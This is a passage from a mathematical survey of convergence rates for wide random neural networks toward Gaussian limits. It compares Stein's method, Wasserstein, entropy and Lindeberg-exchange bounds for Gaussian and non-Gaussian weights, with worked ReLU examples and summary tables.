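For vectors, Favaro and colleagues use a multidimensional form of Stein's method. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, and let $\|M\|$ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $M$. Their bound on the convex distance is

$$d_C(F,G)\le 402\,\big(\lambda^{-3/2}+1\big)\,d^{41/24}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A-K\|^2}.$$

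The matrix has $d^2$ entries, each with a mean squared error of order $1/n$, so the square root is of order $d/\sqrt n$. The bound is therefore of order $d^{65/24}/\sqrt n$ when $\lambda$ stays away from zero. The exponent $65/24$ has no deeper meaning, as the paper points out, and comes from the recursive technique of the proof. Going from one input to ten multiplies the bound by about 511, so the width must be about 261,000 times larger to keep the bound the same.

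The constant is large even for two inputs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases, $C_W=2$ and two perpendicular inputs, scaled so that each output has variance 1, we have $\lambda=1-1/\pi\approx0.68$ and $\mathbb{E}\|A-K\|^2\approx 11.8/n$. The bound is about $12{,}500/\sqrt n$, which is below 1 only for widths above 157 million.

Favaro and colleagues conjectured that the true rate is $1/n$, as for a single output, but could not extend the second use of Stein's equation to several outputs. The test function in that step is bounded but can change arbitrarily fast. A bounded test function is enough in one dimension, but in several dimensions the proof needs a bound on the second derivatives of the equation's solution, and the available estimates require a smoother test function.

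### Optimal transport recovers $1/n$ in Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport bounds a Wasserstein distance by constructing the two random vectors together. Given $A$, the vector $F$ has the distribution of $\sqrt A\,N$, where $N$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and $G$ has that of $\sqrt K\,N$. Using the same $N$ for both gives

$$W_2(F,G)^2\le\mathbb{E}\big\|\sqrt A-\sqrt K\big\|^2\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\|A-K\|^2}{\lambda}.$$

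Andrea Basteri and Dario Trevisan used this idea to prove a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ at any depth. Like a single use of Stein's equation, the coupling handles each value of $A$ separately, so it loses the cancellation between them. For one output of the ReLU network at width 1,000, the coupling gives a distance of about 0.035, while the true $W_1$ is about 0.001.

In 2023 Trevisan removed the loss by comparing the averaged density of $F$ with that of $G$. In a Taylor expansion of this density around $K$, the linear term contains only $\mathbb{E}[A]-K$, and the quadratic term is of order $\mathbb{E}\|A-K\|^2$. Both are of order $1/n$. The expansion fails for the rare networks where $A$ is nearly singular, so Trevisan treats them separately. Celli and Peccati report that this gives a bound of order $1/n$ in every $p$-Wasserstein distance with $p\ge1$, the distance that averages the $p$-th power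 of the displacement. The bound holds at any fixed depth for Gaussian weights, a Lipschitz activation (one with bounded slope) and invertible limiting covariances. No faster rate is possible, because the distance between two vectors is at least the distance between their first coordinates, where the $1/n$ lower bound for a single output applies.

A Wasserstein bound does not directly control probabilities. Favaro and colleagues note that, when the limiting covariance is diagonal, Trevisan's theorem implies a bound of order $n^{-2/3}$ on the convex distance, which is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ but slower than the conjectured $1/n$.

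### The entropy argument

Celli and Peccati reach $1/n$ in total variation, and hence also in convex distance. They use relative entropy, which for a vector $F$ with density $p$ is

$$D(F\|G)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\varphi_K(x)}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi_K$ is the density of $G$. Two classical inequalities convert entropy into distance. Pinsker's inequality is $d_{TV}(F,G)\le\sqrt{D(F\|G)/2}$, and Talagrand's inequality gives $W_2(F,G)\le\sqrt{2\|K\|_{op}D(F\|G)}$, where $\|K\|_{op}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K$. Both take a square root, so a distance of order $1/n$ requires an entropy of order $1/n^2$.

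The entropy can be that small because it is quadratic in the error in the density. If $p=\varphi_K(1+\varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon$ small, then $D\approx\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(G)^2]$. For a single output with variance 1, the density correction from the previous section is $\varepsilon(x)=\tfrac V8(x^4-6x^2+3)$. The polynomial in parentheses has mean square 24 under the Gaussian, so $D\approx\tfrac{3}{16}V^2$, and Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of at most about $0.31V$. This bound is less than twice the true value, $0.175V$.

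We have to average over $A$ before taking the entropy. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance $A$ relative to one with variance 1 is about $(A-1)^2/4$, so taking the entropy first and then averaging gives about $V/4$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound of $0.35\sqrt V$, which is only of order $1/\sqrt n$.

The full proof for vectors runs as follows.

1. Call a draw of the earlier layers good if $\|A-K\|_{op}\le\lambda/2$. Then every eigenvalue of $A$ is at least $\lambda/2$, so $A$ is invertible and the output has a density. By Markov's inequality, the other draws have probability at most $4\,\mathbb{E}\|A-K\|^2/\lambda^2$, which is of order $1/n$.
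2. Apply Pinsker's inequality to the good draws only. This restriction is essential for ReLU. A bias-free ReLU network outputs exactly zero with positive probability, which makes the entropy of the unrestricted output infinite at every width.
3. Connect $G$ to the restricted $F$ by a family of random vectors $F_t$ that changes smoothly from $t=0$ to $t=1$, and expand the entropy of $F_t$ relative to $G$ in powers of $t$. The entropy is zero at $t=0$ and cannot be negative, so there is no first-order term. The change in density that is linear in $A-K$ averages to a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[A]-K$, and the entropy contains its square. Apart from a factor for the probability of the good draws, the result is
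$$D\le C_1\,\|\mathbb{E}[A]-K\|^2+C_2\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A-K\|^8}.$$
4. Insert Hanin's estimates, by which $\|\mathbb{E}[A]-K\|$ is of order $1/n$ and $\mathbb{E}\|A-K\|^8$ is of order $1/n^4$. Both terms are then of order $1/n^2$.
5. Take the square root and add the probability of the draws set aside in step 1. Both contributions are of order $1/n$.

A similar split gives the same rate in $W_2$. The theorem holds at any fixed depth, for ReLU and nearly every other common activation, and for derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The constants are explicit in $d$, $K$ and the moments of $A-K$. For the ReLU network with two perpendicular inputs, the total variation bound is about $1{,}250/n$ at large widths. It falls below 1 at a width of about 1,300, whereas the Stein bound in the weaker convex distance falls below 1 only at a width of 157 million. The new bound is still loose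 for practical purposes, because guaranteeing an error of 0.01 requires a width of about 125,000.

### What non-degeneracy rules out

All of these constants grow as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so the theorems assume non-degeneracy: the limiting covariance matrices must be invertible. For a continuous activation that is not a polynomial, Celli and Peccati cite a simple sufficient condition. With biases, the inputs only have to be distinct. Without biases, no input may be a multiple of another. (Their formal definition also includes the first layer, whose matrix is always singular when there are more than $n_0+1$ inputs. With one hidden layer, the argument above only needs the output matrix $K$ to be invertible.)

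When $K$ is singular, the cause is often an exact relation in the network. A bias-free ReLU network satisfies $F(2x)=2F(x)$, so including both $x$ and $2x$ as inputs makes $K$ singular. The same network also satisfies $F(x)=x\cdot\nabla F(x)$, so its output and its $n_0$ partial derivatives at $x$ are linearly dependent. Favaro and colleagues avoid this by using derivatives only in directions perpendicular to $x$.

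In other cases $G$ lies in a subspace that the finite network's outputs may leave, and the convex distance can then be 1. Comparing $F$ instead with a Gaussian vector that has the network's own covariance $\mathbb{E}[A]$ avoids this problem. For smooth activations, Celli and Peccati prove a total variation rate of $1/n$ for this comparison without assuming that $K$ is invertible.

Nearly identical inputs make $K$ nearly singular. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer and two inputs of equal length at an angle of 0.1 radians, $\lambda$ is about 0.005, and the factor $\lambda^{-3/2}$ in the Stein bound is about 2,900. The true error does not grow this way. The difference between the two outputs has a relative variance of about $5/n$, the same as a single output. Total variation and convex distance do not change under an invertible linear map, so we can replace the pair with $F(x_1)$ and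 $(F(x_2)-F(x_1))/0.1$. The limiting covariance of the new pair is close to the identity, so the theorem applies with a moderate constant.

For three nearby inputs, the error of a ReLU network really can be large. Place three inputs of unit length on a circle around the origin, each at an angle $\theta$ from the next, and consider

$$F(x_1)-2\cos\theta\,F(x_2)+F(x_3).$$

A neuron that is active at all three inputs, or inactive at all three, contributes zero to this combination. Only a neuron that switches on or off between $x_1$ and $x_3$ contributes, and each neuron switches with probability $2\theta/\pi$. With $\theta=0.001$ and 1,000 neurons, no neuron switches in 53 percent of networks, and the combination is then exactly zero. Under the Gaussian limit, it is zero with probability zero. The outputs for which the combination is zero form a plane, which is convex, so the convex distance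 is at least 0.53. At each input separately, the total variation distance is about 0.0009.

This is consistent with the $1/n$ theorem, whose constant depends on the inputs. Here $\lambda$ is of order $\theta^3$. The Gaussian approximation becomes accurate only when many neurons switch between the inputs, which requires a width much larger than $1/\theta$.

### Distances between random functions

At any fixed width, the lower bound in the example rises to 1 as $\theta$ goes to zero. So as a whole function, the ReLU network is at total variation distance 1 from its Gaussian limit at every width. Functional central limit theorems for ReLU therefore need a distance that stays small when functions differ only slightly in shape.

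Most results for whole functions use a Wasserstein distance based on the size of the function $f-G$, where $f$ is the network and $G$ is the Gaussian process, instead of the distance between two vectors. The $L^2$ version averages the squared difference over the inputs. The supremum version uses the largest difference over all inputs, so a small distance also guarantees accuracy at the worst input. Stronger versions include derivatives. The distance $d_2$, which is weaker than the $L^2$ version, is the largest gap between $\mathbb{E}[h(f)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[h(G)]$ over test functions $h$ with bounded second derivatives.

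A covariance kernel on a continuum of inputs has infinitely many eigenvalues with a finite sum, so they tend to zero and have no positive lower bound. This makes square roots of covariances harder to compare. For positive numbers, $|\sqrt a-\sqrt k|\le|a-k|/\sqrt k$ is a good bound unless $k$ is small. Without a lower bound on $k$, we can only use $|\sqrt a-\sqrt k|\le\sqrt{|a-k|}$, which turns an error of $n^{-1/2}$ in the covariance into an error of $n^{-1/4}$ in its square root. Favaro and colleagues use an operator version of this weaker inequality, and their full argument gives a rate of $n^{-1/8}$. The result holds at any fixed depth, in $L^2$ for ReLU networks on the sphere and in the supremum distance, including derivatives, for smooth activations.

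Halving a bound of order $n^{-1/8}$ requires 256 times the width. The same paper obtains the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in $d_2$. A smooth test function can be expanded directly in $A-K$, so the proof needs neither a square root nor a lower bound on the eigenvalues.

### Why the smoothness of the activation matters

Earlier functional theorems had much slower rates for ReLU than for smooth activations. Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, gave the first functional bounds, for one hidden layer on the sphere with random signs as outgoing weights. They start with a polynomial activation of degree $r$. The network is then itself a polynomial in the input, with a finite list of random coefficients, and a central limit theorem for vectors applies to that list. The distance in the supremum version is of order

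$$\left(\frac{n_0^{\,5r-1/2}}{n}\right)^{1/6}.$$

For a cubic activation and ten input dimensions, the width must exceed $10^{14.5}$ before this bound becomes small. For the pure power $t^r$, the bound improves to order $\sqrt{n_0^{\,2.5r-1.5}/n}$, which lowers the required width to about $10^6$.

Some dependence on the input dimension is unavoidable. With the activation $t^2$, the network is a random quadratic form, and Eldan and colleagues cite random matrix results that imply this form is far from any Gaussian law when $n$ is much smaller than $n_0^3$.

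For other activations, the proof approximates $\sigma$ by a polynomial. It expands $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, and cuts the expansion off at some degree $Q$. Cammarota, Marinucci and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative functional central limit theorem for shallow neural networks*, use the same idea for networks with Gaussian weights in both layers, and their bound shows the trade-off. If $J_q$ is the coefficient of degree $q$, then for $Q\le\log_3\sqrt n$,

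$$d_2(f,G)\le \frac{C\|\sigma\|}{n^{1/4}}\sqrt{\sum_{q\le Q}J_q^2\,q\,3^q}+\frac32\sqrt{\sum_{q>Q}J_q^2},$$

where $\|\sigma\|$ is the root mean square of $\sigma$ under the Gaussian. The left term is the error of the polynomial network and grows exponentially in $Q$, so $Q$ can only grow like $\log n$. The right term is the cost of cutting off the rest. Smooth functions have rapidly decreasing coefficients, which makes this cost small. The kink in ReLU makes its coefficients decrease only like $q^{-5/4}$. The tail is then of order $Q^{-3/4}$, and the bound is of order $(\log n)^{-3/4}$. Raising the width from a thousand to a million lowers it by a factor of only 1.7.

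For tanh the coefficients decrease like $e^{-C\sqrt q}$, and the rate improves to $e^{-c\sqrt{\log n}}$, which decays faster than any negative power of $\log n$ but slower than any negative power of $n$. Polynomials have only finitely many nonzero coefficients, and a refined version of the theorem gives them a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

Eldan and colleagues state a logarithmic rate for ReLU with exponent 1, but they bound the coefficients by $q^{-3/2}$, which fails at large degrees. The corrected exponent is $3/4$, which gives a slower rate, and later papers quote the theorem with that exponent.

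Cammarota and colleagues also report a 2022 result by Adam Klukowski. For ReLU with one hidden layer, incoming weights drawn from a sphere and random signs as outgoing weights, the $L^2$ distance is of order $n^{-3/(4n_0-2)}$. This is a power of $n$, but the exponent shrinks as the input dimension $n_0$ grows. The rate is better than $n^{-1/8}$ up to $n_0=6$ and worse above that. At $n_0=784$, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image, the exponent is below 0.001.

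The logarithmic rates for ReLU come from the polynomial approximation. Favaro and colleagues do not use one, and they obtain $n^{-1/2}$ for ReLU in $d_2$, where Cammarota and colleagues had $(\log n)^{-3/4}$. However, Favaro and colleagues bound the supremum distance only for smooth activations.

The table collects the rates for Gaussian weights, except where it names random signs.

| Result | Distance | Rate in the width $n$ | Conditions |
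|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues, several inputs | convex | $n^{-1/2}$ | any depth, invertible covariances |
| Trevisan, several inputs | $p$-Wasserstein | $n^{-1}$ | any depth, Lipschitz activation, invertible covariances |
| Celli and Peccati, several inputs | total variation, $W_2$ | $n^{-1}$ | any depth, invertible covariances |
| Eldan and colleagues, functions | supremum; $L^2$ for ReLU | polynomial $n^{-1/6}$; ReLU $(\log n/\log\log n)^{-3/4}$ | one hidden layer, sphere, random signs |
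| Klukowski, functions | $L^2$ | polynomial $n^{-1/2}$; ReLU $n^{-3/(4n_0-2)}$ | one hidden layer, sphere, random signs |
| Cammarota and colleagues, functions | $d_2$ | polynomial $n^{-1/2}$; ReLU $(\log n)^{-3/4}$ | one hidden layer, sphere |
| Favaro and colleagues, functions | $L^2$ for ReLU; supremum with derivatives for smooth $\sigma$ | $n^{-1/8}$ | any depth |

### Lifting a bound from finite sets to functions

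A natural way to extend a finite-input bound to whole functions is to apply it on a grid of inputs and refine the grid, but the constant in the bound usually grows with the number of inputs. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, found conditions under which this approach still gives convergence for whole functions despite the growth.

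They begin with Basteri and Trevisan's bound for one hidden layer. The error at $d$ inputs is at most a fluctuation of the covariance matrix divided by $\sqrt{\lambda^+}$, where $\lambda^+$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $K$. The fluctuation grows at most in proportion to $d$. If $\lambda^+$ also grows in proportion to $d$, which they call the effective-rank condition, the bound becomes $D\sqrt{d/n}$ with $D$ independent of the inputs. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives a bound of $D/\sqrt n$ on the root mean square error per input, which doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

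The proof then extends the bound to whole functions in three steps. First, it constructs $f$ and $G$ jointly so that the error on the grid is as small as possible. Second, it uses the grid average to control the $L^2$ size of $f-G$, up to a mesh error that vanishes as the grid becomes finer with the width fixed. Third, because $f-G$ is a polynomial of degree at most $r$, its $L^2$ size controls its largest value. This gives a supremum distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ on any compact set of inputs, whereas earlier bounds at this rate required the inputs to lie on a sphere.

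The effective-rank condition requires the rank of $K$ to stay bounded however many inputs there are, which excludes ReLU, tanh and every other activation with an invertible $K$ on arbitrarily large input sets. Polynomials satisfy it on the grids, but the explicit constant contains the factor $(r+1)^{n_0}$, which exceeds one million for a cubic activation in ten dimensions. For other activations, Wiederhold and colleagues sketch a version in which the grid can no longer become arbitrarily fine at a fixed width and the rate worsens with the input dimension. Extending the result to deeper networks is also difficult, because the finite-input bound for them requires a Lipschitz activation, and polynomials of degree two or more are not Lipschitz.

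Wiederhold and colleagues leave open whether $n^{-1/2}$ is the true rate for polynomial activations, since the single-input lower bound is only of order $1/n$. A theorem of Celli and Peccati gives the rate $1/n$, though neither paper spells out the argument. The coefficients of the random polynomial form a finite vector that is Gaussian given the hidden layer, and its average covariance equals the limiting one exactly. This covariance is invertible on the subspace that the coefficients span, so the theorem bounds the $W_2$ distance between the coefficient vectors by a constant times $1/n$. On a compact set, a polynomial's largest absolute value is at most a constant times the size of its coefficient vector, so the supremum distance is also of order $1/n$. The argument needs finitely many coefficients, so it does not extend to ReLU or tanh.

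## Weights that are not Gaussian

Many networks do not start from Gaussian weights. In *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Ross (2026) cite uniform initialization, two-valued weights in networks that store each weight in very few bits, and fine-tuning, which starts from weights changed by earlier training. If non-Gaussian weights are independent with mean zero, the usual variance and finite moments, the Gaussian limit still follows the same recursion after the first layer as it does for Gaussian weights, a property called universality.

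Universality does not extend to the biases. Each neuron has only one bias, so there is no averaging over many biases, and the limit would still depend on the shape of a non-Gaussian bias distribution. The theorems below therefore assume Gaussian or zero biases. The rate of convergence is not universal either, because it depends on the third and fourth moments of the weights.

### Why the Gaussian proof fails

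At one input, the output is

$$F=b+\sum_{j=1}^n a_j w_j,\qquad a_j=\sqrt{\frac{C_W}{n}}\;\sigma\big(z_j^{(L)}\big),$$

where the $w_j$ are the last layer's weights, rescaled to variance 1. Once the hidden layers are fixed, the $a_j$ are constants. The proofs for Gaussian weights at any depth relied on $F$ then being Gaussian with variance $A=C_b+\sum_j a_j^2$. If the $w_j$ are uniform, $F$ is a weighted sum of uniform variables plus a bias. If they are $\pm1$ and there is no bias, $F$ takes at most $2^n$ values. In both cases $F$ no longer has the distribution of $\sqrt A\,N$, and the integration by parts that turned $F f(F)$ into $A f'(F)$ is no longer exact.

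The output can be discrete even after averaging over all the layers. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases, weights proportional to $\pm1$ in both layers, and an input with a single nonzero coordinate. Each hidden neuron is active with probability one half, and all active neurons have the same value. Up to scale, a neuron's value times its outgoing weight is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ with probabilities $1/4$, $1/2$ and $1/4$, which is the distribution of half the sum of two fair $\pm1$ coin tosses. With 50 hidden neurons, the standardised output therefore has exactly the same distribution as the standardised sum of the 100 coin tosses in the Berry–Esseen example. Its Kolmogorov distance to the Gaussian is 0.0398, and its total variation distance is 1.

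### Resampling one weight at a time

Celli replaces integration by parts with a discrete version that Sourav Chatterjee introduced in 2008. Let $w_j'$ be an independent copy of the weight $w_j$, and let $F^{(j)}$ be the output after $w_j'$ replaces $w_j$ while everything else stays the same. Then, with the hidden layers fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}[w_j f(F)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(w_j-w_j')\big(f(F)-f(F^{(j)})\big)\Big].$$

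To check this, multiply out the right side. The weight $w_j$ has mean zero and is independent of $F^{(j)}$, so $\mathbb{E}[w_jf(F^{(j)})]=0$. The other cross term vanishes for the same reason, and the two remaining terms are equal. The difference $f(F)-f(F^{(j)})$ is called a difference operator, and it plays the part of a derivative. A Taylor expansion makes the link explicit, since the difference is approximately $a_j(w_j-w_j')f'(F)$. Multiplying by $a_j$, summing over the weights and adding the exact contribution of the Gaussian bias gives

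$$\mathbb{E}[F f(F)]\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(C_b+\tfrac12\sum_j a_j^2(w_j-w_j')^2\Big)f'(F)\Big].$$

For the Gaussian limit, the factor in front of $f'$ would be the constant $K$. The difference comes from three sources, each of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound:

- The conditional variance $A$ fluctuates around $K$, as it does with Gaussian weights.
- The squares $w_j^2$ fluctuate around 1. This error involves the fourth moment of the weights and disappears for weights of $\pm1$.
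- The Taylor expansion leaves a remainder of order $\sum_j|a_j|^3$, which is $n$ terms of size $n^{-3/2}$.

Celli's theorem bounds both the Kolmogorov distance and $W_1$ by a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ at any fixed depth. The first bound is for Kolmogorov distance, although the paper's abstract refers to total variation. The activation must be Lipschitz, which allows ReLU, and the biases must have positive variance, which keeps the limiting variance away from zero.

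The theorem also requires the weights to have a finite moment of order $5\cdot2^{L+1}$, which is the 20th moment for one hidden layer and the 320th for five. Gaussian, uniform, two-valued and exponential weights have finite moments of every order, so they satisfy this condition at every depth. A Student $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has finite moments only below order $\nu$, so it would need more than 20 degrees of freedom at $L=1$ and more than 320 at $L=5$. The constant in the bound depends on such moments, which can be very large even when they are finite. For example, the 320th moment of a standard Gaussian is about $3\times10^{331}$.

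The doubling with each layer comes from the recursion that controls the conditional variance. Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the variance of a neuron in layer $\ell+1$ given layer $\ell$. Celli shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big|A^{(\ell)}-K^{(\ell+1)}\big|^{2p}\le\frac{C}{n^p}+C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big|A^{(\ell-1)}-K^{(\ell)}\big|^{4p}} .$$

To bound a second moment in the last hidden layer, we need a fourth moment one layer down, an eighth moment two layers down, and so on. The proof solves Stein's equation for the function $\sigma^2$, and the slope of the solution can grow like the square of the neuron's value. The proof then uses Hölder's inequality to separate this slope from the error in the variance, which raises the order of the moment.

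Much of this requirement comes from the method. With one hidden layer there is no recursion, and Celli's intermediate results need only six finite moments for the Kolmogorov distance and four for $W_1$. If that network also has no biases, the Berry–Esseen theorem needs only three. For bounded Lipschitz activations such as tanh, $\sigma^2$ is Lipschitz, so a Wasserstein bound on one layer directly controls the conditional variance in the next. Celli's result then needs six moments at every depth.

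For several inputs, Celli proves the same rate in convex distance. The required moment doubles again, to order $5\cdot2^{L+2}$. The covariance matrix $K^{(2)}$ must be invertible, and in deeper networks the average slope $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(G)]$ must be nonzero for the limiting Gaussian $G$ in each layer from the second on. The second condition fails for even activations such as the cosine, because their slopes at $t$ and $-t$ cancel. Celli uses this condition to get an explicit lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting covariance, but that eigenvalue may be positive even when the condition fails.

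### Swapping weights layer by layer

*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) transforms the network into one with Gaussian weights, for which bounds already exist. It uses the Lindeberg exchange, a method from the 1920s for proving the central limit theorem. In a sum of $n$ independent terms, each of size about $1/\sqrt n$, the method replaces the terms one at a time with Gaussian variables of the same mean and variance. At each swap, a smooth test function of the sum is expanded to third order. The swap doesn't change the average of the expansion up to second order, so it changes the test function's average by at most the order of a third moment, $n^{-3/2}$. All $n$ swaps together therefore change that average by at most order $1/\sqrt n$.

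This argument works unchanged for the last layer of a network. The difficulty begins one layer earlier, where the sum is a vector with one coordinate for each of the $n$ neurons it feeds. The Taylor remainder then contains $n^3$ third derivatives, and bounding them all directly gives a total error bound of $n^3/\sqrt n=n^{5/2}$. When the widths differ, this bound goes to zero only if the width of each hidden layer grows faster than the sixth power of the width of the next hidden layer.

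Giovagnini and colleagues avoid the extra factor by swapping the last layer first and working backwards. When they reach a hidden layer, all the weights after it are already Gaussian, and they average over these weights before expanding. Suppose that $y$ is the vector of neuron values in the last hidden layer. Without biases, the averaged test function depends on $y$ only through

$$q(y)=\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(y_i)^2 .$$

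A single neuron changes $q$ by order $1/n$, so the roughly $n^3$ third derivatives with respect to three different neurons are each of order $n^{-3}$. The $n$ third derivatives with respect to a single neuron are each of order $1/n$. The sum of all third derivatives therefore stays bounded as the width grows, and swapping this layer adds an error of only order $1/\sqrt n$. The same argument applies recursively to earlier layers.

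This recursion requires a smooth activation. The averaged test function is an expectation over a Gaussian with variance $q$, and by the heat equation, differentiating it once in $q$ requires two derivatives in space. The number of derivatives required therefore doubles with each layer. Without biases, $\sigma$ must be bounded with $3\cdot2^{L-1}$ bounded derivatives, which is 3 for one hidden layer and 48 for five. Gaussian biases remove the doubling because they keep the variance above $C_b$ and smooth the test function in every layer. Three bounded derivatives are then enough at any depth. Tanh and the sigmoid meet both conditions, while ReLU meets neither.

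With Gaussian biases, the original test function only has to be bounded, so it can be the indicator of any event. Giovagnini and colleagues therefore obtain the rate $1/\sqrt n$ in total variation as well as in $W_1$. In their proof, the weights after the first layer need only a finite third moment. The first layer must be Gaussian because its sums have a fixed number of terms.

In $W_2$ their rate is about $n^{-1/4}$, with or without biases. (The exponent printed in the theorem would give $n^{-1/8}$, but the proof gives $n^{-1/4}$. The step for the last layer also uses a fourth moment, although the stated assumption is a third.) They first replace the last layer, at a cost of $1/\sqrt n$, and then bound the mean squared error of the conditional variance by writing

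$$(A-K)^2=(A^2-K^2)-2K(A-K).$$

The average of each part on the right is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bounding the two parts separately ignores the cancellation between them and gives $\mathbb{E}(A-K)^2\le C/\sqrt n$, whose square root is of order $n^{-1/4}$. Celli's recursion bounds $\mathbb{E}(A-K)^2$ directly by $C/n$. Using that bound here gives a $W_2$ rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for bounded Lipschitz activations, Gaussian biases and weights with six finite moments, so the slower rate comes from bounding the parts separately.

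Giovagnini and colleagues also simulate networks with three hidden layers, sigmoid activation and Laplace-distributed weights, at widths from 16 to 8,192. The measured distances shrink as the width grows, but the experiment cannot determine the rate. The number of simulated networks is proportional to the width, rising from 800 to about 410,000, so the sampling noise also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This noise alone would produce a Kolmogorov distance of at least about 0.03 at the smallest width and 0.0014 at the largest.

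### Earlier bounds under other assumptions

Balasubramanian and Ross allow any Lipschitz activation and do not require the limiting covariance to be invertible. Their bound on $W_1$ for finitely many inputs goes to zero as the hidden widths grow, whatever their relative rates of growth. It requires the weights to have a finite third moment in the last layer and slightly more than four finite moments in the others. If all moments of the weights are finite and every hidden layer has width $n$, the rate for $L$ hidden layers is $n^{-(1/6)^L+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. This is nearly $n^{-1/6}$ for one hidden layer and $n^{-1/36}$ for two. At the rate $n^{-1/36}$, halving the bound requires multiplying the width by about 69 billion.

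The factor of one sixth per layer comes from a cube root and a square root. Balasubramanian and Ross's version of Stein's method first bounds the error for test functions with three bounded derivatives. To extend the bound to Lipschitz test functions, they smooth those functions over a distance $\delta$. This adds an error of order $\delta$ and multiplies the original error $e$ by $\delta^{-2}$, so the best choice of $\delta$ gives a total of order $e^{1/3}$. Carrying the bound from one layer to the next introduces a further square root. They presume that the optimal rate is $1/\sqrt n$, but note that it may need extra assumptions when the covariance is singular.

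Balasubramanian, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Random Field Approximation via Stein's Method*, treat the network as a whole function on the sphere and bound $W_1$ with respect to the largest difference over all inputs. Their bound covers general weights and Lipschitz activations at any depth, but each hidden layer must be far wider than the next. With ten input dimensions and all moments finite, the width must grow faster than the 43rd power of the next layer's width, so the bound gives no information when the widths are equal. If the activation has three bounded derivatives, the third power is enough. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the condition to their proof, which controls every hidden layer as a full vector, much like the naive Lindeberg swap. The condition doesn't matter for one hidden layer, because the output dimension is fixed.

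| Result | Distance | Rate at equal widths | Finite moments | Activation and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celli, one input | Kolmogorov, $W_1$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | order $5\cdot2^{L+1}$; 6 if $\sigma$ is bounded | Lipschitz, Gaussian biases |
| Celli, several inputs | convex | $n^{-1/2}$ | order $5\cdot2^{L+2}$ | Lipschitz, Gaussian biases, conditions on covariance and slope |
| Giovagnini and colleagues, one input | total variation, $W_1$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 3 | three bounded derivatives, Gaussian biases |
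| Giovagnini and colleagues, one input | $W_2$ | about $n^{-1/4}$ | 4 | three bounded derivatives with biases, $3\cdot2^{L-1}$ without |
| Balasubramanian and Ross, several inputs | $W_1$ | $n^{-(1/6)^L+\varepsilon}$ | all, for this rate | Lipschitz |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, functions | $W_1$, largest difference | none beyond one hidden layer | order above $2(n_0-1)$ | Lipschitz |

### When the error really is of order $1/\sqrt n$

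With Gaussian weights the true error at one input is of order $1/n$, so the slower rate for general weights could be a weakness of the proofs. A network with one hidden layer shows that it depends on the weights. Take the earlier ReLU example, with no biases, $C_W=2$ and standard Gaussian first-layer neurons, but let the last layer's weights have any distribution with mean 0, variance 1, third moment $\mu_3$ and fourth moment $\mu_4$. The output is a sum of $n$ independent terms $w_j\sqrt{2/n}\,\sigma(z_j)$. Its variance is 1, and its third and fourth cumulants are

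$$\kappa_3=\frac{4\mu_3}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\approx\frac{2.26\,\mu_3}{\sqrt n},\qquad \kappa_4=\frac{6\mu_4-3}{n}.$$

The third cumulant measures skewness and is zero for every symmetric distribution. For Gaussian weights $\mu_4=3$, and $\kappa_4=15/n$ agrees with the earlier value $3V$.

Active neurons have a continuous distribution, so the terms do not lie on a grid. The classical expansion of the distribution function then applies. If $\mu_3\neq0$, the leading error is largest at zero, where

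$$P(F\le0)-\tfrac12\approx\frac{0.399}{6}\,\kappa_3\approx\frac{0.150\,\mu_3}{\sqrt n}.$$

The rate $1/\sqrt n$ cannot be improved for such weights. If the weights are symmetric and have a finite fourth moment, the $1/\sqrt n$ term vanishes and the leading Kolmogorov error is $0.0229\,\kappa_4$, which is of order $1/n$.

| Last-layer weights | $\mu_3$ | $\mu_4$ | Leading Kolmogorov error | At width 1,000 |
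|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm1$ | 0 | 1 | $0.069/n$ | 0.00007 |
| Uniform | 0 | 1.8 | $0.18/n$ | 0.00018 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 | $0.34/n$ | 0.00034 |
| Laplace | 0 | 6 | $0.76/n$ | 0.00076 |
| Exponential, shifted to mean 0 | 2 | 9 | $0.30/\sqrt n$ | 0.0095 |

Uniform and two-valued weights make the output more nearly Gaussian than Gaussian weights do. For weights of $\pm1$, we can prove this directly. A random sign times the value of an active ReLU neuron is a standard Gaussian, so the output is exactly Gaussian given the number of active neurons. The relative variance of this conditional Gaussian's variance is $1/n$, compared with $5/n$ for Gaussian weights, and the earlier proposition bounds the total variation distance by $8/n$. By contrast, a network with exponential weights would need a width of about 760,000 to match the error of Gaussian weights at width 1,000.

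Skewed weights do not always produce a skewed output. With tanh in place of ReLU, $\sigma(z)^3$ averages to zero, so the output's third cumulant is also zero for any last-layer weights with a finite third moment.

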